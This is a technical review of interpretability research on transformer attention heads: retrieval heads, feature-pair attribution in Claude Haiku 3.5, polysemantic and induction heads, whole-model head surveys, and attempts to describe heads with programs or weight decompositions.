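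Rival codes for the river caused most of the drop in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models from four families got at least 97% right without a rival code and between 25% and 52% right with at least one. Similar sentences about other things reduced accuracy much less, which fits Oskin's finding that a model can find the right label among several.

But when a text gives two codes for the river, the question has no single right answer. A model that split its probability equally between them would lose 0.69 in log-probability. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 with one rival code in a text of 2,048 tokens, so about half of its loss could come from the ambiguity of the question.

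Liu also measured attention to the correct sentence, using the eight heads in each model that attended to it most when nothing else was in the text. This measure explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' losses, while text length explained 2–8%. Liu did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so the result is only a correlation.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened on attention in *DYSCO*. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to trace a path. Accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. The query-focused heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% in most steps, but they gave it less attention as the list grew.

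Ye and colleagues used these heads to pick out the most relevant tokens at each step, then added a constant to those tokens' attention scores in every head of the model. On two benchmarks with 128,000-token texts, this improved Qwen3-8B's results by up to 25% in relative terms. The gain is evidence that weak attention to the right passage is one cause of the errors. Because the change affected every head, it does not show which heads had attended too weakly.

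### Training with retrieval heads removed

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model through training. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of a large set of instructions twice, once normally and once without its retrieval heads, and then trained it to prefer the normal answers. Its average score across tasks with 128,000 tokens of text rose from 46.4 to 48.7, even though the training examples averaged fewer than 600 tokens.

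Doing the same with other heads removed raised the score to 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on the choice of heads. In Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score from 44.7 to 45.6, while removing random heads instead raised it to 45.9. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker result to retrieval being spread over more heads in that model, which makes it harder to disable by removing only a few.

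## Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, examined on ordinary text

Retrieval heads and name movers got their names from tests that researchers had designed in advance. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic instead built HeadVis, a tool that shows how a single head behaves across a large sample of ordinary text, and used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. Narrower studies had already described two of these heads, but both did more than those studies had found.

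Haiku 3.5 was a commercial chat model. Anthropic retired it from its own platforms on February 19, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, about ten weeks before the study appeared.

HeadVis plots all of a model's heads by simple measures, such as how much literal induction each one does, so a researcher can pick out a head with an extreme value. It then shows texts in which that head attended strongly to a token. It can also break down the attention between any two tokens into contributions from sparse autoencoder features or similar features.

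### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Until 2025, Anthropic's methods could trace how a feature at one word influenced a feature at another, but only by freezing the attention patterns. For some prompts, this leaves out the most important step. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues pointed out in *Progress on Attention* that the interesting part of a multiple-choice question is what determines which answer the model attends to. They called the origin of attention patterns the core remaining problem.

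Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, solved part of it with a method called QK attribution. It starts by writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features:

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, d_m + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_m(i)$ is the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$, $d_m$ is that feature's direction, $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the features miss. Before the softmax, a head's score is a product of the streams at two positions, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

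$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\, w_{mn} + \text{bias and error terms}, \qquad w_{mn} = \frac{d_m W_{QK}\, d_n^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a feature at the current word has strength 3, a feature at an earlier word has strength 2, and the weight between them is 0.5. The pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 points to the score, which multiplies the earlier word's attention weight relative to any other word's by about 20.

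OV attribution does the same for what the head writes. Feature $n$ at the attended position contributes to feature $m$ at the current one by

$$a_{ij}\, f_n(j)\, f_m(i)\; d_n W_{OV}\, d_m^{\top}.$$

QK attribution explains the attention scores but not the attention weights. A word may get most of the attention because every other word scored badly, and finding the features responsible requires checking the other words by hand. In models with rotary position embeddings, the score also depends on position in a way the features do not capture.

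Kamath and colleagues first tried the method on a simple case of induction. Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carried the name forward responded to names in general and, more strongly, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model no longer repeated the name and instead predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention, so other heads seem to compensate when these stop attending.

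A head can also use several matches at once. In a version about "Aunt Mary Sue", a feature for "Mary" matched one for "the word after Mary", and aunt-and-uncle features separately matched each other. The two matches contributed independently, with little interaction between, for example, the "Mary" feature and an aunt-and-uncle feature.

The method also gave an unexpected result when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and another set did so when they clashed. The model did not clearly work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the question. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

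### A head that matches rhymes

The first head Luger and colleagues examined is an induction head that can match by sound. In one piece of verse, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction cannot explain this, because "gleam" has not appeared before.

The strongest pair of features in the score links an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the equivalent pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". All the head's flexibility is in the QK circuit, and its output is ordinary copying. It reads a line break and raises the logit of a line break, so a rhyme with the end of an earlier line makes the model more likely to end this line too.

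A line break has no sound of its own, so an earlier head must have brought it information about the sound of "dream", much as a previous-token head does in literal induction.

Other heads in the model match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. The usual induction score can miss the looser kind because it counts only matches between identical tokens. Jermyn and colleagues had seen similar signs in preliminary work on an 18-layer model, including features for induction on surnames and words for directions.

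The published evidence for the rhyming head is a breakdown of one attention link in one text, without an ablation. It shows which features produced that link, but not how often the head matches rhymes or how much the model relies on it.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* gives better causal evidence for induction by meaning. It tested four open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They patched in each head's output just before the word and checked whether this made the second token more likely. A head that copies only the next token should not promote the one after it.

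They then gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, removing these "concept" heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on literal copying. Removing the heads that copy single tokens made the model fail at copying nonsense, but it could still do the other tasks. With 32 of those heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the results of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

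These concept heads may be flexible in a different way from the rhyming head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that they attend to the end of a word and write a largely language-independent representation of its meaning. The rhyming head finds its match by sound but copies an exact token.

### Line widths, split years and split words

The second head was known for its part in a counting task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) studied how Haiku 3.5 decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word will fit. Several early heads share the counting. Luger and colleagues returned to one of these heads, which attends from each line break to the previous line break and helps the model measure the line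 between them.

On ordinary text, the same head did two other things:

- **Split years.** Haiku 3.5 reads a year from 1000 to 1999 as two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- **Split words.** The head often attends between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

Joining years and joining words could be the same function, so Luger and colleagues checked whether the head treats them differently. They collected its query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly, and plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. Years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, and the three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at. They treat the plots as a source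 of hypotheses rather than proof, because vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score.

The examples and the feature pairs both suggested, reasonably but wrongly, that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in turn in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off, and because they used only one prompt, it is unclear whether the cut-off would be the same in others. They found the exception only because they could test every year, which would be much harder for a rule about something like relevant information.

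Looking at a wider range of text had already helped in the line-width study. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. They predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the model's tracking of line length, and it did. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction of a line break were mostly related to code, such as ">>" and "}}". The disruption tended to be larger when the counting heads attended more to the string.

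Most attention heads may be polysemantic. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are. Later layers can distinguish a polysemantic head's functions from its output alone, because a head can write in many directions. A single MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

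A stricter test of the line-width head would be to replace it with three simpler heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce its output. Luger and colleagues propose this but have not done it.

### Choosing an answer, or marking what is relevant

The earlier paper *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* reports that Chinchilla uses two kinds of head to pick the letter of a multiple-choice answer. "Content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the final position. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the right letter, and then copy it.

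Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku 3.5 answers a question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Part of the query-key match came from the constant bias in the query, which makes these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. A feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. The researchers tested their account by weakening the "correct answer" feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one, and the results supported it. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because much of the relevant input was in the error term.

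A separate study, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), found heads with a similar role in four families of open models, Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The researchers gave the models factual questions with four options, then added a passage arguing for a wrong one. When the passage changed the answer, they replaced each head's output with its output from a neutral version of the prompt. This restored much of the right answer's probability only for a few heads in the middle layers. The most important head in Llama 3, L17H24, copies whichever option it attends to, so the misleading passage works mainly by changing where the head attends.

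On these four-option questions, L17H24's outputs formed four distinct clusters, one for each option. The clusters may result as much from the questions as from the head, so they don't establish that the head exists to choose between A, B, C and D.

The answer head in Haiku 3.5 looked very different on ordinary text. None of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. Its query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud, so the plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours did not do so for this head.

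Feature pairs were more informative. The same kind of match appeared in a multiple-choice question, a programming function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. The attended position had a feature marking its content as relevant, and the current position had a feature for being about to produce that kind of content. The head then copied the marked content. Luger and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier context by identifying what is about to come up again. The dialogue fits this description, but one example does not show whether the head keeps track of who said what.

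Each example involved entirely different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice never occurred with the key feature for sentiment. The head might do one general thing or many specific things that follow the same template.

To investigate, the researchers compared features after passing them through the head's key weights:

$$\text{similarity}(m,n) = \cos\!\big(d_m W_K,\; d_n W_K\big).$$

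If this is close to 1, the head's queries can hardly distinguish the two features. The features most similar to "correct answer" by this measure also marked relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. They had almost nothing in common with it in the residual stream, so the head's weights make them similar. The query side showed the same pattern. For the year behaviour of the line-width head, by contrast, the most strongly connected features were all about years.

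This is good evidence that the head treats different kinds of relevance alike, and the researchers' best guess is that it has a single function. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no exact description to test. "Relevant content" is also a very loose category, since almost anything a model copies could count as relevant. A useful description would have to specify in advance which content the head will ignore.

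### A head that attends to what does not belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, with some names of people and teams, but the examples showed no obvious rule. In one text about basketball, it attended to the player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head links things that don't go together. They wrote sentences to test this and found that it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

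They then tested 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in a certain country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random guessing would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

The head's weights show how this works. The researchers took the query vector for each country and the key vector for each city, and subtracted each set's mean. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.47. Its similarity to the keys of foreign cities was 0.01. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

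The head therefore finds the foreign city indirectly, by lowering the scores of the cities that belong. The softmax then shifts attention to whatever is left. In an invented example, the four local cities each score −2 and the foreign one scores 0. If the head attends only to these five, the foreign city receives about 65% of the attention, although nothing raised its score. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It resembles the behaviour of the heads in the banana example that attend when a colour and an object clash.

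The head's pattern was less clear on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved several places in the same region with no odd one out. In one especially puzzling case, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The feature pairs solved part of the puzzle. The strongest pair linked an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country in it. To test whether the mismatch mattered, the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with other names and measured the attention to "a":

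| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Attention almost disappeared when the name matched the rest of the text, as same-set suppression predicts. But Ivory Coast got more than three times the median attention for other African countries. A mismatch alone doesn't explain that difference, so something else about Ivory Coast must also contribute.

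The researchers then looked for how a Zambian feature had reached the word "a". The only earlier word in the text related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. Using HeadVis, which can rank every head by its attention between two chosen tokens, they found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso". Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads. The two heads compose through the key, as a previous-token head and an induction head do, but the information passed between them identifies a country instead of a word.

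An attention map would show only a seemingly meaningless link from "Ivory" to "a". The swaps support the first half of the explanation, that the later head responds to a mismatch with Zambia. The second half relies on the earlier head's attention and weights. Ablating that head and checking whether attention to "a" falls would test it directly.

Luger and colleagues think suppression is only part of what the head does with places. They also analyze where the head attends, but leave open what it writes when it finds something that does not belong. It might help the model notice a false statement or prepare for a change of subject, but the attention evidence cannot distinguish between these.

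### Testing a written description

A full test would use a written description of a head to predict where the head attends across many ordinary texts, then count the wrong predictions. Luger and colleagues have not done this for any of the four heads. The 185 city sentences come closest, but the researchers wrote them to fit their hypothesis. Luger and colleagues suggest that a second model could do the checking once a description is precise enough.

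*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to produce such descriptions automatically. It treats each pair of features as a rule of the form "if $a$ appears and $b$ comes later, make this output more or less likely". These rules make definite predictions, so they can be proved wrong. But describing a head that responds to hundreds of kinds of relevant content might require a very long list of rules.

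The explanations also depend on which features the researchers use. Luger and colleagues used a set of 10 million, trained on Haiku 3.5 for earlier work. Anything these features miss ends up in the error term. Features can also make a simple computation look complicated. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a different range of character counts, but the model's count is easier to understand as a single position along a curve. To detect the end of a line, a head rotates this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Described in terms of features, the same step is a long list of feature pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different statistical method to split the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts. If two such methods gave the same explanation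 of a head, that explanation would be less likely to be a product of the chosen features.

Other researchers can now look for similar heads. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. To use the released code on a new model, researchers first have to write the parts that run the model and record its attention. Luger and colleagues note that splitting attention into feature pairs also requires a separately trained set of features. They would like to see the tool used on long transcripts, where it could help explain how a system prompt guides a conversation.

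Individual heads may also not be the right unit to describe. Jermyn and colleagues trained a simplified substitute for an attention layer, whose features could each draw on several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into simpler components without regard to heads. It reports that most of the query and key components have some weight in every head of their layer, which it describes as weak evidence that computations are spread across heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect this, but they know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together.

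## Surveys of every head in a model

Researchers found most of the heads described so far because those heads stood out on a test or in a chosen task. Four groups have instead examined every head in a model, which gives some idea of how typical those examples are. One group reports that short programs can imitate most heads' attention patterns, which seems to conflict with another group's report that almost every head does a mixture of things.

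### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers. They used each layer's output just before $W_O$ mixes the heads together. At that point it is a row of 768 numbers, 64 from each head, so they could cut every feature's direction into 12 slices and see which heads wrote it. The share of feature $m$ that belongs to head $k$ is

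$$\text{share}(m,k) = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{m,j} \rVert},$$

where $d_{m,k}$ is head $k$'s slice of the feature's direction. For each head, one of the researchers looked at the ten features with the largest share and at the texts that activated them most.

All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had two clear roles. The other 118, or 82%, wrote features of several unrelated kinds. The headline estimate that about 90% of heads are polysemantic includes every head except the 14 whose features were all closely related.

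One person made these judgements, and some were borderline. All ten features of L5H10 track the topic of a text, but the annotator called the head polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. The method is also better at showing that a head has several roles than that it has only one, since a second role may not appear among the top ten features. It misses anything several heads do together. In a two-layer model, for example, Kissane and colleagues found a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which", and three heads contributed to it.

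They confirmed one case without using features. L10H2 seemed to copy digits, such as the 8 from "Image 2/8" to a later "Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 raised the loss most on both tasks. Wang and colleagues had listed the same head as a backup name mover, which would be a third role.

The survey provides a check on roles that other researchers had found through particular tasks:

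| Head | Role in a targeted study | Most prominent features in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token head | Variants of the word "of" |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token head | Repeated tokens |
| L4H11 | Previous-token head | Previous token |
| L6H9 | Induction head | Induction |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition head | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
| L9H9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names |
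| L10H10 | Backup name mover, letter mover | Completing capital letters |

Most of the roles reappear in the descriptions, but the S-inhibition role of L7H9 does not. That head is one of three that are enough to switch GPT-2 small's answer in the indirect-object task, yet its description doesn't suggest any connection with names. This role may be a minor part of what the head does on ordinary text, or a special case of something more general.

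The survey also lists a few heads that track context over a long range. L0H9 follows context such as headlines and numbered lists. L1H8 has a very small share of such features. Kissane and colleagues suggest that L11H3, in the last layer, may use distant context to adjust how confident the model's predictions are. None of these heads is part of the circuits described earlier. "Long range" is relative here, because the autoencoders were trained on texts of only 128 tokens.

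A feature from the two-layer model shows how a head can track a topic. The feature is active in texts about pets and raises the logits of pet-related words. The head that contributes most to it attends back to words like "dog" and "canine". When the feature was strongly active, such words accounted for over 90% of the variation in its strength.

### Two induction heads in one layer

GPT-2 small has several induction heads that seem to do the same job, including L5H1 and L5H5, but their features suggested a difference. L5H1's features were mostly active when at least two consecutive tokens matched earlier text, as when the model has read "A B C" and then reaches "A B" again.

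Kissane and colleagues tested the heads L5H5 and L5H1 by repeating random token sequences of different lengths. When only one token matched, L5H5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that came next in the earlier copy, while L5H1 put less than 0.3 there. With two or more matching tokens, L5H1's share rose to over 0.7.

They then took real passages with a longer match and replaced one token so that only the last token still matched. L5H1's attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped doing induction, while L5H5's attention to that token was still 0.43. L5H1's direct effect on the logit of the correct token also rose sharply with a longer match, but L5H5's stayed about the same.

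Having both kinds of head is useful because short matches are often misleading. After "the", a one-token match could point to almost any earlier noun, but after "Secretary of the" there may be only one earlier continuation. Matching longer phrases also helps explain why L5H1 attends so far back, since repeated phrases tend to be further apart than repeated single words. It is less clear how L5H1 detects the longer match, because the autoencoders describe what the attention layers write, not what determines where the heads attend.

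### The position signal in the indirect-object task

Kissane and colleagues used the same features to answer how the induction heads encode where "John" first appeared, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. They found three features in layer 5 that mattered for the indirect-object task. All three depended on whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and", rather than on the distance between the two mentions, which had seemed likely.

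To test this, they changed every name and added text both before the sentence and between the two mentions of the repeated name, keeping only that name's position relative to "and". They then moved the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention from these sentences into the originals. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting that output to zero, so the signal cannot be a simple distance. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept just 44%. With five other substitutes, it kept between 29% and 68%.

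This rule is rather narrow and would not help in a sentence that introduces the two people separately. The model may track position another way in such sentences.

### Programs that imitate attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe attention heads in runnable code. They recorded each head's attention on short, simple stories and gave examples to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote a Python function to predict the head's attention pattern from the text alone, then revised the function once after seeing its best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150.

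They compared each program's weights $\hat{a}_{ij}$ with the head's real weights $a_{ij}$ using

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat{a}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat{a}_{ij})}.$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head had a mean overlap of 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B. An overlap of 69% means that the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place. Two of these means differ in the paper's appendix, which gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

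In GPT-2, a program written for another head did better than the head's own program 96% of the time. The programs that fit best therefore seem to describe patterns common to many heads rather than patterns particular to one. When each head was matched only with its own program, the mean overlap was 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama.

A program can also score well without reproducing the behaviour a head is named for. One of the examples that Hayes and colleagues gave the language model shows the attention of L0H1, the duplicate-token head, on a sentence with no repeated words. Almost every token listed gives at least 97% of its attention to itself. A program that always attends to the current token would fit this sentence nearly perfectly, but it would fail at the second "John" in the indirect-object task.

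Hayes and colleagues tested the programs causally by replacing the real weights in the running model with those the programs predicted, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which makes the right token about 14% less probable on average. They could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions, but each set had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

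They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the function of those heads, but the test shows at most that a program can replace the QK circuit. The programs replace only the attention pattern, so each head's own OV circuit still determines what it copies.

### How much of this is the sink

Attention sinks make both results look better than they are. A head that gives 97% of its attention to the first token would overlap 94% with a one-line program that always attends there. Such a program does not describe the other 3%, which may be the only part that carries information. Hayes and colleagues report that programs of this kind fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, but acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex.

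The first quarter of heads to be replaced were the ones their programs fit best, so they probably included many that mostly attend to a sink. Models can often do without such heads, so a fair test of a program compares the performance lost by replacing the head with the performance lost by deleting it.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measured how much accuracy newer models lose when heads are deleted. They ranked heads by their average attention to the first token and deleted the highest-ranked. In Gemma-3-4B, deleting 12.5% of heads lowered average accuracy on eight sets of multiple-choice questions only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

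Deleting a quarter of the heads did more harm. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.4% and perplexity rose by 34%. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1% and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Some of these heads are evidently useful, at least some of the time. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also warns against relying on first-token attention alone. It uses other measures as well, such as the size of the first token's value vector, and these pick out different heads.

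Perplexity rose more in both of these models than in the best result with programs, where it rose 16%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it is consistent with the programs preserving something that deletion destroys. Part of that could be the small, steady output a head produces while it attends to a sink.

Hayes and colleagues also compared their programs with a simple pattern based on position. Using this pattern for 5% of heads in TinyLlama raised perplexity more than tenfold. The programs did far better, but sinks may help explain this too. In the two Mistral-7B layers tested, Oskin found that spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head. If the simple pattern also moved attention away from the sinks, a program could do better just by leaving that attention on the sinks.

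### Where attention goes in Mistral-7B

Oskin also surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels, leaving out attention sinks. For each head, Oskin sorted attention into categories by where the attended token was and how it related to the current one.

About 60% of all attention went to sinks. Oskin defined sinks broadly, as the first 64 tokens of each passage, every line break and any token that received more than 5% of the passage's attention. A character's name in the opening sentence would count as a sink, even if a head attended to it for the information it carried. The table breaks down the other 40%.

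| What the head attended to | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| Tokens 2–8 back | 18.1% |
| Tokens 9–64 back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction (the token after an earlier match) | 3.4% |
| An earlier copy of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
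| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |

More than half of the non-sink attention went to the nearest 64 tokens. Content words further back received 18.4% of it, or about 7% of all attention. Distant function words and punctuation seemed to act as extra sinks, since attention to them barely helped predict the next word.

Induction accounts for only 3.4% of attention, which is surprisingly little for the best-known type of head, but a share of attention doesn't measure influence on the model's predictions. Oskin picked 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word and tested a simple rule that predicts whatever followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a basic word-counting predictor raised its agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Similar rules based on most of the local categories added almost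 nothing. These categories may still matter a great deal, because combining nearby words into phrases would help the model without directly indicating the next word.

The choice of occurrence mattered, since always using the latest one added only 0.6 to 0.7 points and the best of four methods based on the text alone added just under one point. In one case the model was continuing "said the", and the heads attended to a passage hundreds of tokens back, "said my convict to the sergeant". Only the word "the" matches directly, so the heads were using something about the scene that a search for repeated phrases would miss.

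The heads gave more attention to tokens that followed longer matches. A token after a one-word match received 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance, and a token after a two-word match received 3.8 times as much. Of the 107 heads that responded most strongly to one-word matches, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones. L5H1 is therefore unusual only in how sharply it prefers longer matches.

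Very few heads concentrated their attention on one category. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. In the median head, the largest category received only 23% of the non-sink attention.

### How one head can be both simple and mixed

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and divides the rest equally among five of Oskin's categories. A program that always attends to the first token would overlap with this head by 67%, close to the average that Hayes and colleagues report for GPT-2. Oskin would discard the 80%, find that each category holds a fifth of the rest, and classify the head as diffuse. Both results would be correct, so most of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies treat sinks.

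The texts differ as well. Short stories contain little distant text for a head to attend to, and simple sentences offer fewer opportunities for unusual behavior. A head could show one pattern throughout a children's story but several in a novel.

Neither study counts how many functions a head has. A name mover might copy a name from 5, 30 or 200 tokens back, and Oskin's categories would split this one function into three. When Oskin merged the categories into four broad families, 191 heads became nearly pure. The other 833 still mixed families, so the narrowness of the categories explains only part of the mixing. Conversely, a head that uses distant content for several unrelated functions would look pure.

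One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is polysemantic: it links line breaks, the two halves of a year and the pieces of a long word. A few lines of code might still describe where it attends, because a short program can contain several rules.

Kissane and colleagues' estimate comes closest to answering the question because it depends on the content heads write rather than the position they read from. It relies on human judgement and covers one old model, but it agrees with Oskin's result that heads with a single clear job are uncommon. Scoring the programs again with sink attention removed would show how much of the overlap remains, and so how far heads follow simple rules when they are reading something.

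### Reading a head from its weights

Some researchers have tried to infer a head's function directly from its weights because, unlike attention patterns and outputs, weights do not depend on the text a researcher chooses. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored heads in six models for how strongly their weights carry out each of 20 operations, and found heads that earlier studies of the same operations had missed. They also generated descriptions of heads automatically, and human judges found most of the descriptions plausible.

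Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, did not start from a list of operations. They used singular value decomposition, the method with which Merullo and colleagues had found the channel between S-inhibition and name-mover heads, and applied it to every head in Llama 3.2-1B. It splits the QK circuit into pairs of directions:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_m \lambda_m\, q_m k_m^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_m \lambda_m\, (x_i \cdot q_m)(x_j \cdot k_m).$$

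Each pair adds to the attention score when the current position matches $q_m$ and the earlier one matches $k_m$, and $\lambda_m$ determines how much the match counts. A similar split of the OV circuit gives the directions that the head reads and copies. The formula leaves out the rotation that Llama models use to encode position, so it is a better description of what a head matches than of how far away the match can be.

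Cho and colleagues took the three strongest directions of each kind in every head. They had a language model describe each direction from the texts that matched it best, then scored the description by how well it identified other matching texts.

In the most striking result, one of L11H25's query directions responds to words about festivals, and the paired key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. In a text that mentions Halloween and then a pumpkin, the head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Its OV circuit has a direction for Halloween and pumpkin spice, so the head probably adds the information that this is a Halloween pumpkin rather than an ordinary vegetable.

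The researchers tested this description by setting that pair's $\lambda_m$ to zero, which disrupted the head's attention from "pumpkin", as they had expected. The result links the attention in that text to one pair of directions, but it does not show that the head affects the model's predictions. "Halloween head" would be a misleading name, because another pair of directions in L11H25 concerns places, in phrases such as "from" followed by a location.

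Cho and colleagues caution that a high score is not evidence that a direction means anything, since earlier work obtained plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of the real directions scored zero, perhaps because they represent something more abstract than particular words.

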